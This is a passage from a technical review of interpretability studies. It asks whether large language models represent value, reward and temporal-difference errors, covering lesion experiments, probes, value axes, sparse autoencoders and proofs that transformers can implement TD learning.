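To test whether the model needs these coordinates, the researchers set 1% of the coordinates to zero in one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model and had it solve 500 math problems. They did this separately in layers 2, 3, 4 and 5.

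| Coordinates set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random coordinates | 74.6% |
| Coordinates that a next-token probe relied on | 76.4% |
| Coordinates with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Coordinates chosen by Wanda, which combines weights and activity | 65.8% |

Removing the value neurons reduced accuracy sharply, particularly in layer 5, where it fell to 1.2%. A drop that large could mean that the model can no longer write sensible text, so the researchers also tested it on factual questions. With the value neurons in layer 2 removed, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on grade-school math and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. It rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

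This suggests that the lesion mainly affects reasoning, but the length of the answers could also explain the difference. Suppose the lesion gives every token a 0.2% chance of containing a mistake that makes the answer wrong. A five-token answer would avoid such mistakes 99% of the time, and a 300-token solution 55% of the time. Accuracy on the math problems would then fall from 75.2% to about 41%, close to the 37.0% measured for layer 2, while factual recall would hardly change. Testing the lesion on a long task that needs no reasoning, such as copying a passage, would help distinguish the two explanations. The lesion also did the least damage at layer 2, so the results there may not apply to layers 3 to 5.

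Xu and colleagues describe their lesion results as preliminary and name two possible confounds. The selected coordinates may change when the probe is trained on a different set of solutions, and they may overlap with coordinates with very large activations.

The second, more serious problem is that setting a large coordinate to zero also rescales the others. Models like Qwen divide the vector by a measure of its length before passing it to each part of a block. Suppose 3,583 coordinates have a size of 1 and one has a size of 100. Setting the large one to zero cuts the length from about 117 to 60, so the next part of the model receives all the others at almost twice their usual size. This would disrupt the model even if the large coordinate had nothing to do with value.

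Random coordinates are a poor control because if a layer has three very large coordinates, a random 1% will include at least one of them only about 3% of the time. Wanda, the control that takes activity into account, did the most damage of the four, reducing accuracy to 48.2% in layer 3.

The researchers therefore ran four more controls in layer 2, using published methods for finding unusually large or influential parts of a model. The most harmful control removed "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate comparisons between vectors. It reduced accuracy to 65.8%, while removing the value neurons reduced it to 37.0%. So large coordinates of the kinds tested don't seem to explain most of the damage in layer 2. The same controls would be more informative in layers 3 to 5, where the damage was greater. Replacing each value neuron's activity with its average instead of zero would also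 help, because it would keep the vector's length close to normal.

There is some evidence that the selection is stable. The researchers compared the value neurons of a base model with those of two versions that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. At 99% pruning, the base model shared about 44% of its value neurons with each version, compared with about 1% expected from random selection. But very large coordinates could also stay in the same places during further training, so the overlap does not rule out the main confound. The researchers thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, which they say improved their understanding of the results.

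### Steps that change the chance of success

Xu and colleagues also looked for what they call dopamine neurons, coordinates that carry a TD error. They split each solution into paragraphs and had the model continue several times from the end of each one. The share of continuations that reached the right answer gave an estimate of the value at that point. The error for a paragraph is

δ = γV(after the paragraph) − V(before it)

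If 2 of 8 continuations succeed before a paragraph and 7 of 8 succeed after it, then the prediction error δ is about 0.88 − 0.25 = 0.63, and the paragraph probably contains an important idea. A paragraph with a mistake would have a negative δ.

They trained a second probe to predict these errors from the model's activity, averaged over the paragraph. They trained and tested it only on errors larger than 0.3 in either direction. They chose this threshold to focus on steps that matter, but it also removes some noise. With eight continuations at each point and a true value of 0.5 throughout, chance alone would produce an error this large about 21% of the time, and smaller errors would be even more common.

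The researchers measured success with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the errors. Averaged over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.15 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.28 with a threshold of 0.3, and 0.19 with a threshold of 0.4. Again, pruning most coordinates made little difference.

A much simpler signal, with no information about the size of the error, could produce a correlation of 0.28. Suppose helpful and harmful paragraphs are equally common, and the signal indicates only which kind a paragraph is. If it is always right, its rank correlation with the error will be 0.87. To reach 0.28, it needs to be right only 66% of the time.

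The signal could also follow value instead of change in value. If successive values have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, then the ordinary correlation between the current value and the latest change is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

With ρ = 0.8, this is 0.32. The threshold probably makes the problem worse. After a rise of more than 0.3, the new value must be above 0.3, and after a fall of more than 0.3, it must be below 0.7, so high values tend to go with positive errors. To show that a coordinate carries an error, researchers would have to find that its activity rises with the new value and falls with the old one.

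The paper also plots the activity of one coordinate in layer 5 during four solutions. The activity peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when the model makes a mistake. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the plots may not be typical. A value signal would also rise after a good step and fall after a bad one, so the plots don't show whether the coordinate tracks value or prediction errors.

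Before training the probe, the researchers rescaled each coordinate using its average and spread over the whole response. This puts large and small coordinates on the same scale, so very large activity is less of a concern for dopamine neurons. But it also makes the probe's input for one paragraph depend partly on text the model wrote later.

As a practical test, they used the probe to guide the model's reasoning. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for the next one, and the program kept the candidate with the highest predicted error. Average accuracy on the math problems across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for the best alternative, asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct.

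The probe's advantage is less consistent than it looks from the averages. It beat the best alternative for each model by 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 percentage points, but nobody would know in advance which alternative would work best for which model. A probe trained on the harder math problems also worked on grade-school ones, where it raised a Llama model's accuracy from 90.7% to 94.4%.

The search cannot show that the signal is a TD error rather than a value. All four candidates follow the same text, so the value before the paragraph is the same for each. Subtracting it from all four scores doesn't change which one is highest, so a probe for value would pick the same candidate as a probe for TD error if both were accurate.

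### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used a method closer to the reward games to test whether Qwen3 8B keeps track of how likely its current approach is to succeed. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash. A user replies +1 if the new paragraph meets the criterion and −1 if it doesn't. The player guesses wrong at first, discovers the criterion at a random point, and gets every later paragraph right on the first try.

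Qwen did not play this game. It read the conversations with the player's turns presented as its own, and the researchers recorded its activity during the first paragraph after the discovery. They split this paragraph at the word or symbol that meets the criterion. The value axis at a given layer is

v = average over conversations of (mean h after the split − mean h before it)

where h is the residual stream at one token. Suppose the criterion is a dash and the paragraph is "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The calculation subtracts the average vector for "I just ate a sandwich" from the average for "and I absolutely loved it". To measure the value of any other text, the researchers take the cosine similarity between h and v at each token and average the results.

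They tested the axis on 25 criteria not used to build it. In layers 21 and 22, the axis separated tokens before the split from tokens after it with an AUC above 0.95. They then used the layer 21 axis on several unrelated tasks.

Qwen was asked whether its answers to 455 problems from a difficult math competition were correct. Its activity lay further along the axis when the response was "yes" than when it was "no". When Qwen was asked whether the answers were incorrect, its activity lay further along the axis for "no", so the axis does not simply respond to the word "yes". The activity just before the response also separated answers that Qwen usually called correct from those it usually called wrong, with an AUC above 0.75.

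Qwen also sometimes backtracks during a solution, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". Solutions with at least one such phrase had lower values than those without, even at the same distance from the start. The value dropped sharply just before the model backtracked.

Adding the axis to the model's activity also changed these behaviors. Pushing Qwen toward high value made it more likely to say that a partial solution would succeed and less likely to backtrack. It also wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Pushing it toward low value had the opposite effects and added rambling explanations to the code.

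In other experiments, the researchers changed Qwen's preferences by training 50 versions of it to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Before training, that word had the highest value on the list in 21% of tests, about the rate expected by chance. After training, it had the highest value in 36.2%. The increase appeared in 44 of the 50 models and carried over to ordinary sentences containing the word. When the researchers told a model to use its preferred word in the names in a program, it wrote fewer comments.

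The trained models picked the preferred word 88% of the time, so the word often did not have the highest value even when the model favored it. The increase also appeared only when the word was in the model's own response. When the same word was in the user's message, the rate barely changed, from 19.3% to 20.2% in the ten models tested. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how attractive an option is.

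### Value, confidence or progress?

In the math problems, value and confidence are almost the same thing. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the probability of being right. If a model's confidence in its answer is 80%, its expected reward would be 0.8.

Rewards of different sizes would separate confidence from value. In the two-step game, suppose the model knows that the best choice at the apple is worth 2 points and the best choice at the orange is worth 6. It can be equally confident at both fruits, but the value of the orange is three times as high. The axis would measure confidence if the activity along it were the same at both fruits, and would be closer to value as reinforcement learning defines it if the activity were higher at the orange.

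Because of how the researchers built the axis, it could also partly represent having finished a task. By the first paragraph after the discovery, the player already knows the criterion and has stated it before starting to write, so its chance of success should be high both before and after the dash. The difference is that after the dash, the player has done what it set out to do. If the axis partly represents finishing a task, that would also explain why pushing a model along it makes the model write less code and check its work less often.

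A direction that tracks progress through a paragraph would also separate the tokens before the split from those after it. The held-out criteria don't test for this because their paragraphs have the same order. The researchers listed the 30 tokens that the axis makes most likely. Some relate to reward, such as the Chinese for "bonus points", but many others suggest continuation, including "again", "further", "also" and "next time". Splitting some of the earlier, unsuccessful paragraphs at matching points would show how much of the axis comes from position alone.

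Token position cannot explain all the results. The drop before backtracking is the opposite of what position would predict, and the comparison between solutions with and without backtracking used tokens at similar positions.

The results for code are harder to interpret. Qwen read correct solutions to 225 programming problems and altered versions of them. The original usually had the higher value. The difference was largest when the researchers shuffled the lines, fairly large when they replaced the variable names with single letters, and smaller when they added real bugs. Code with single-letter names still works, so its chance of success should not change. The axis may partly respond to how normal or readable a text looks, which is often correlated with correctness.

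Jiang and colleagues also tried an alternative, the boundary axis, which compares the paragraph in which the player discovers the criterion with the next one, after a +1 has confirmed the guess. This seems a better match for value, because the player's expected reward should rise between the two. After preference training, the preferred word scored higher on the boundary axis in both the user's message and the response. Adding the boundary axis to an option in the user's message raised the rate at which the original model chose that option from 37.7% to 44.1%, while adding the value axis there did not raise it. The researchers suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, but its two paragraphs also come at different points in the conversation.

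Related evidence comes from models that actually received rewards. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained several models in a maze of neutral symbols, then calculated one direction from rewarded routes and another from punished routes. The two directions were almost exactly opposite. Adding the punishment direction made models backtrack, refuse requests and express uncertainty, similar to the effect of pushing Qwen toward low value.

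These effects also appeared in models that had not been trained in the maze, so Han and colleagues argue that the training used a direction that already existed. On math and general knowledge questions, the direction distinguished correct from incorrect answers even when the model was similarly confident in them, so it seems to represent more than confidence. However, a measure of how well things are going is a value rather than a prediction error.

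### Sparse autoencoders for feedback and exploration

Researchers have used SAEs to study other quantities related to reward. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues wanted to measure what models learn from human feedback. In one experiment, they trained small models to write positive continuations of film reviews. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. It was the sum of the ratings divided by 5, so a word rated +3 raised the reward by 0.6.

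The researchers then trained SAEs on the five layers whose weights had changed most and compared sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the SAE outputs for "great" and "okay" as the model's implicit reward for "great", and the negative of the distance between those for "awful" and "okay" as its implicit reward for "awful". They trained a probe to predict these implicit rewards from the SAE outputs and compared its predictions with the real rewards.

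This method finds reward signals, not value or prediction error signals, because it has no term for what the model expected. The plus and minus signs come from the researchers' labels, since a distance has no sign. A model that had never received feedback would probably separate "great" from "awful" too, so running the same analysis on the original model would show how much the feedback added.

The study of *Little Alchemy 2* is closer to the Llama experiments. Pan and colleagues found latents in Llama 3.1 70B that correlate with uncertainty and empowerment, then switched off the best latent for each. Without the empowerment latent, the model's choices depended even less on empowerment. Without the uncertainty latent, most of its moves were invalid, so the researchers could not tell whether its use of uncertainty had changed. A latent can therefore correlate well with a quantity and also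 be involved in something more basic, such as understanding the task.

The results were different for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off its empowerment latent had little effect, but switching off its uncertainty latent made its choices depend less on uncertainty, and it discovered fewer elements. Making either latent more active did not improve the larger model's play.

Empowerment resembles a value because it measures how many future discoveries an element could lead to. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. The researchers start with estimates from a neural network and update them during the game. They multiply an element's score by one fixed factor when a combination succeeds and by another when it fails. Neither factor depends on whether the outcome was expected, so these updates do not use a prediction error. A latent that follows empowerment is evidence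 that a model represents future prospects, but it is not evidence of how the model learned them.

### Comparing the signals

The studies use similar words for different things:

| Study | What counts as reward | What decides the reward | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demircan and colleagues | points in the prompt | the rules of the game | TD error, averaged over several steps |
| Xu and colleagues, value neurons | a correct final answer | an answer key | value |
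| Xu and colleagues, dopamine neurons | a correct final answer | an answer key | change in value over a paragraph |
| Jiang and colleagues | meeting a hidden criterion | a scripted user | value, confidence or progress |
| Marks and colleagues, film reviews | positive words | human ratings of words | reward |
| Pan and colleagues | discovering new elements | the rules of the game | future prospects |

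The models also get their information about value from different sources. Llama had to learn the worth of each fruit from the points in its prompt. A model solving a math problem is given no rewards, so any estimate of how well it is doing must come from its training and the text of the solution. Value neurons could therefore exist in a model that cannot learn from rewards in its prompt. Conversely, a model could keep track of points in a game and still judge its own reasoning poorly.

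The activity of dopamine neurons would be most comparable to the TD error when the player reaches the orange in the two-step game, which improves the player's prospects but brings no reward. The errors for paragraphs in the middle of a math solution are of the same kind. The averaging in the Llama study makes these errors hard to isolate, and the math study hardly tests the errors that occur when a reward arrives.

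The methods would be easier to compare if researchers used them on the same model and task. They could build a value axis for Llama 3 70B from conversations about hidden criteria, then measure the model's position on it at every "pick" in the two-step game, where they can calculate the Q-values. If the position followed those values, its change from one "pick" to the next, together with any points received, would estimate the TD error without an SAE. They could then check whether the latent in block 34 follows this estimate, especially after the rewards or transitions change.

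## Does a TD-like latent show that the model performs TD learning?

A TD-like latent does not by itself show that the model performs TD learning. A model can have a latent that closely follows the TD error and still learn in some other way, or not learn from rewards at all. Demircan and colleagues conclude that "LLMs implement TD learning", but acknowledge that they lack a "circuit-level understanding" of where the latents come from. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as latents and attention heads, that together carry out one computation.

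### Four claims in one

The statement that Llama performs TD learning combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read the error from the model's activity | a match with δ in new runs, with reward and expectation varied separately | the latent follows reward alone |
| The model uses the signal | edits that change behavior as predicted, and more than matched controls do | the edit damages something else |
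| The model computes the signal from reward and expectation | separate inputs for the two, with opposite signs | the signal comes from a count or a comparison of scores |
| The model uses the signal to update a value | a change at one step that alters the value of the preceding action at later steps | the values come from averaging past rewards |

Evidence for one claim does not establish those below it. For example, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* trains a probe to predict errors that the researchers calculated, which tests only whether the errors can be read from the model. In their grammar experiment, Zhou and colleagues could read an error signal and change the model's output by editing it, but the unedited signal did not produce error-driven learning.

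The lesions in Llama give evidence mainly about whether the model uses the latent. They give little evidence about how Llama computes the latent or whether the model updates a value.

### Where would a transformer keep its values?

Llama has fixed weights and no table of Q-values to update. At each new token, its computation starts again from that token's vector, and it can use earlier steps only through attention to what its blocks computed at earlier tokens.

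Attention in each block can read only the output of the block below. A result computed in block 34 at one "pick" can therefore reach a later "pick" only from block 35 onward, unless it passes through the words Llama writes, and "Left" or "Right" carries very little information about values.

The block 34 latent cannot play the role of the error in Q-learning, where each error corrects a value that is then used to compute a later error. If the latent's activity at one step corrected a value, the corrected value would exist only in block 35 or above, so it could not affect the same latent at the next step. Any expectation that the latent reflects must come from the first 34 blocks, without using the latent's own earlier activity.

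Llama may go back over the record at every token and use its blocks as successive rounds of learning. This is more plausible than a chain of updates with each error in a higher block than the last, because in such a chain, a single latent in one block would not follow the errors over a whole game.

### A transformer that does run TD learning

The transformer in Wang and colleagues' proof learns in rounds like this. It estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. It describes each state s by a list of numbers, φ(s), and the estimated value is a weighted sum of these numbers, w·φ(s). Each layer changes the weights w as follows:

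new w = w + (α/n) × (sum of δ × φ(s) over all n transitions in the prompt)

The transformer does not represent w explicitly. Its prompt is a table with one column per transition, and each column holds φ for the current state, γ times φ for the next state, and the reward. A final column holds only the state whose value the transformer has to estimate.

Each layer changes only the entry that initially holds the reward. Attention compares the two states in a column with the starting states of all the transitions. It adds the entries of transitions that began in states like the column's next state, and subtracts the entries of transitions that began in states like its current state. The entry then holds the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current state, which is a TD error. The next layer repeats the process with the new errors. The final column has no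 reward or next state, so its entry becomes the negative of the value, and flipping the sign gives the answer.

The game with the orange shows what this looks like. Suppose every episode takes the same path and pays 6 points. Let α = 1 and γ = 0.99, and give each state its own entry in φ. The errors are:

| Layers completed | δ on seeing the orange | δ on receiving 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
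| 1 | 2.97 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 0.38 |

The error moves from the points to the orange, as in ordinary Q-learning, but over successive layers instead of successive episodes. Each layer averages over all the transitions, so the table is the same whether the prompt contains one of these episodes or thirty.

Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's latents with a Q-learning model whose errors shrink as episodes repeat. If Llama worked like Wang and colleagues' transformer, the errors would instead shrink in higher blocks, and a latent in any one block would stay about equally active each time the same reward was repeated. In a stable game, the only kind of TD learning that a transformer is proven to run would therefore match the Q-learning model's errors rather poorly.

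### What training finds

To see whether training produces these weights, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on 4,000 random tasks, with every weight free to change. Averaged over 30 training runs, the final weights closely matched those in the proof, up to a scaling factor. But TD learning did not appear when the transitions or the descriptions of the states were the same in every task.

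The one-layer version shows that a network can produce the output of TD learning without subtracting an expectation. It learned weights that don't use the next state and that combine past rewards according to how similar their states are to the one in question. The output is still exactly one round of TD learning, because the error equals the reward when all values start at 0.

Wang and colleagues used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that ordinary transformers apply to their attention weights. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later constructed a version with softmax. In the paper's trained transformers, the weights on reward and discounted next value were positive and the weight on current value was negative, as the formula for δ requires. But these weights come from the point in training when the match was best. The proof that the estimates approach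 the true values also requires very selective attention. With γ = 0.99, more than 99.5% of the attention at each state has to go to transitions that began in the same state.

Both of these constructions estimate values but do not choose actions. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, proved that one layer of linear attention can perform an update of SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. The transformer receives the current weights for the Q-values in its prompt and returns new ones, which a separate program uses to continue playing. They trained the transformer by supervised learning, comparing its output with the correct SARSA update.

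### Why the proof does not cover Llama

Unlike these transformers, Llama receives each transition spread over many tokens, so it would first have to bring the state, the next state and the reward together. Each token in Llama can also attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In Wang and colleagues' construction, every transition can attend to later ones, and in Xie and colleagues' construction, the value of the next state passes back to the column before it. Llama would have to do the equivalent computation at later tokens, which neither proof covers.

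The biggest difference is in the training. Wang and colleagues' transformer had to estimate values, whereas a language model may not need to do so to predict text.

Wang and colleagues also found weights that implement three other learning algorithms, including one that tracks the average reward per step. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) gives an existence proof for a learner whose attention depends on the scores of earlier examples. A proof that a transformer can run an algorithm makes that algorithm a reasonable hypothesis, but doesn't favor it over the other algorithms a transformer can run.

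### A transformer that learns from rewards in another way

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer that learned from rewards in its prompt, and found no sign of TD learning. The prompt recorded random exploration of a new environment. Each "memory token" held one transition, consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. A final query token gave the current state, and the transformer had to output the best action.

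The experiments used two kinds of environment, a 5 × 5 grid and a tree-shaped maze with up to 127 states. In the grid, the transformer did almost as well as possible after seeing the reward once. Q-learning agents that trained on the same records until their errors stopped shrinking did worse.

The transformer also behaved differently from the Q-learning agent in the mazes. Q-learning spreads value backwards only along moves that the agent has made, so a place that the agent visited only after leaving the reward gains no value. The Q-learning agent did poorly from such places, while the transformer often found its way back to the reward, probably because it had learned to reverse moves. Llama's grid task cannot test for this difference because every episode ends at the goal.

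Fang and Rajan then tested whether the transformer used values. They trained linear probes to predict the value of the current state from the query token. In the grid, the probes were accurate, but they were even more accurate when the researchers calculated value from the straight-line distance to the goal, although the agent could not move diagonally. The transformer seemed to represent positions, which would let the probes predict values even if it had not learned them, because value depends on position. In the mazes, the probes were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, so the values they found could not have guided the whole route.

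The same check would be easy to run on Llama. In its grid task, the agents' Q-values come to depend closely on the distance to the goal, so a latent that represents distance could look like one that represents value.

The researchers also looked for planning, which would have to use information about the states between the current position and the goal. They measured how much each memory token influenced the decision, then stopped the query token from attending to tokens that involved particular states. Tokens near the current state and near the goal mattered, but blocking attention to those in between made no difference.

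### Results stored in memory

Instead, the transformer did much of the work in advance, in the memory tokens. Fang and Rajan propose a different method for each environment.

In the grid, the transformer computes each state's position and the direction from the current state to the goal, then moves in that direction. By the second layer, probes could read both position and direction from the query token and from individual memory tokens. Blocking attention to tokens near the current state or the goal reduced performance only in the second layer, so the transformer probably compares the two positions there.

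In the mazes, the best action is to go back towards the root, except in the six states on the route from the root to the reward. The transformer marks memory tokens that lie on this route. At decision time, it checks whether any marked token involves the current state. If one does, the transformer reads the correct turn from that token. Otherwise, it goes back towards the root.

The evidence for the marks is fairly direct. Probes could decode from a memory token whether it lay on the route. In the last layer, the query token needed to attend only to tokens involving the current state. When Fang and Rajan further limited its attention to those on the route, the decision stayed the same, but it got worse when they kept only those off the route.

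Like TD learning, marking a route outwards from the reward spreads information backwards from it. But a mark is either present or absent, and the transformer can set it without computing a prediction error.

Fang and Rajan's result shows that a transformer can learn from rewards in its prompt, and have values that can be decoded, without TD learning. It does not show that Llama works this way. Their transformer learned from examples of the best action, in environments with a single reward in a fixed place, so shortcuts like these were useful. Wang and colleagues trained their transformer to estimate values, and it learned TD. The method a transformer learns seems to depend on its training, so neither experiment is good evidence about a model trained on text.

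### Other learners that produce similar signals

Llama could also use simpler methods that give rise to signals resembling δ. One is to average past rewards. When a new reward arrives, the average changes by

change = (new reward − old average) / n

where n is the number of rewards so far. This is the same as correcting the average with a prediction error and a learning rate of 1/n. But a transformer can calculate the average directly, by attending equally to every earlier payment, and never do the subtraction.

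A probe or an SAE could still subtract the average reward from the latest one. For random rewards with a steady average, Wilson and Niv's formula gives a correlation of about 0.97 between this difference and the prediction error of a learner with learning rate α = 0.1.

Llama could also infer what kind of game it is playing. Suppose an action pays 6 points or nothing. In a good game it pays 80% of the time, and in a bad game 20% of the time. A Bayesian player starts with a 50% belief that the game is good. Each win multiplies the odds by 4 and each loss divides them by 4, so the player only has to count wins and losses. The table compares this player with a Q-learner that starts with a value of 3 and has α = 0.1:

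| Points | Belief in a good game before the outcome | Change in belief | Q-learning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 0.80 | +0.14 | 2.70 |
| 0 | 0.94 | −0.14 | −3.57 |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.30 | −3.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −2.89 |

The change in belief has a correlation of 0.94 with the Q-learning error. The two differ most at the first loss, where the Q-learner has its largest error but the Bayesian player, almost certain that the game is good, hardly changes its belief. Long runs of wins followed by a single loss would therefore help tell them apart.

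Llama might instead look up earlier episodes and give more weight to those with high scores. The look-up model that Demircan and colleagues tested copies only the best episode, so it does not cover this method. In softmax attention, the weight of each episode also depends on the scores of the others. Suppose each weight is proportional to e raised to the episode's score, and five episodes came before the latest one. If the latest episode scored 6 points and the others scored 0, the latest gets 99% of the attention. If all six scored 6, it gets 17%. If the latest scored 0 and the others scored 6, it gets about 0.05%. Attention to the latest episode would therefore resemble a prediction error, since it is highest when the outcome is better than usual and lowest when it is worse, but Llama would be using it to choose what to copy.

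There is some evidence for score-based attention in language models. Song and colleagues examined 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3 32B during a writing task with scored attempts. They found that 249 heads attended more to attempts with high scores and 348 attended more to those with low scores. About 100 of the 2,048 heads would pass their significance test by chance. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* also reports heads whose attention depends mainly on score, and intervening on them changed how strongly scores influenced the model. However, the paper states that language models do not literally implement the weights in its proof.

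### What a circuit looks like

To distinguish between these methods, researchers would have to trace how the signal arises and what it affects. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) did this for simpler tasks in Gemma 1 2B. Their prompts gave examples such as "hot → cold, big → small", followed by a new word and an arrow.

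They found two groups of latents. Task-detection latents are active where an example has just been completed, such as at "cold", and 97% of their activity falls on these answer words. Task-execution latents are active where the model has to produce an answer, and 90% of their activity falls on the arrows. Adding an execution latent to a prompt without examples made the model better at the latent's task, usually without affecting unrelated tasks.

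They then tested the connection by removing the strongest detection latent for each task and measuring the activity of the strongest execution latent. Its activity dropped substantially for most tasks, although the link was weak for two. Because they kept the attention patterns fixed, the drop came from what the attention heads passed on, not from a change in where the heads attended.

To find the rest of the circuit, Kharlapenko and colleagues estimated how much each latent affected the model's predictions and kept the most important ones. They scored a circuit by its faithfulness:

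faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term is the model's performance with only those latents active in the layers the researchers searched. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Circuits of 500 nodes scored 0.6 on average, where each node is a latent at one type of token. A large part of the computation therefore remained unexplained, even for these simple tasks. When the researchers removed enough nodes to lower one task's score to 0.3, performance on most unrelated tasks hardly changed.

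A similar study of Llama would need more SAEs. Kharlapenko and colleagues had SAEs for the residual stream and attention output, along with a related tool for the feed-forward networks, and they examined every type of token. The SAEs for the two-step game cover only the residual stream at "pick", so they can't show what happens at the fruit or the points. A TD circuit would also be harder to identify because it has to add and subtract amounts, not just detect a task.

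### Tracing the inputs

Researchers could start by editing the numbers in the prompt. Suppose Right has always led to the orange, where the player always picks the same action. Left has always led to the apple, which is worth 2 points. The transitions then change, and Left leads to the orange for the first time. The player picks the usual action there and receives 4 points. If the values are fully learned, the errors depend on what the orange used to pay:

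| Earlier payments at the orange | δ on arriving at the orange | δ on receiving 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.96 | −2 |

If past payments were higher, the latent should be more active on arrival and less active after the current payment. A latent that tracks reward, position or prompt length would not respond this way.

Path patching, which Demircan and colleagues suggest for future work, could help identify which attention heads pass reward information to the latent. It replaces what one component passes to another and leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers could run Llama on both versions of the prompt, then replace what a single head passes towards the latent in one version with what it passes in the other. After a reward, heads that carry the latest points should raise the latent's activity, and heads that carry earlier rewards should lower it.

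Induction heads are a sensible place to start, and they may also explain the graph results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off all induction heads reduced two small models to chance at predicting token sequences.

Repeating the tests with attention patterns fixed would help show whether the model uses look-up by score. If it does, a higher score affects the latent mainly by changing where the heads attend, so fixing the patterns should remove most of the effect. If the model instead computes the latent by adding and subtracting amounts, much of the effect should remain.

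### Tracing the output

A latent could pass all these tests without updating anything. For instance, a model might get its values by averaging the payments in the prompt, and use a prediction error only to detect a change of rules.

The timing of the lesion could show whether Llama uses the latent to learn or to make the current choice. In Q-learning, an error affects later choices, not the one the player is about to make. Demircan and colleagues describe replacing the block 34 vector before each choice, which could mean only at the current "pick" or at every "pick" so far. Researchers should test the two separately. If Llama uses the latent for learning, a lesion at earlier "picks" should impair its choices more than a lesion at the current one. If the lesion at the current "pick" has the larger effect, the latent probably helps Llama make the choice itself.

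Researchers could also extend the test with inserted errors by blocking attention to the edited token in blocks 35 to 80. An inserted error could affect later choices only through attention in those blocks, so blocking it should remove that effect. If Llama instead works out its values directly from the points in the prompt, the edit should have little effect on later choices even without blocking attention.
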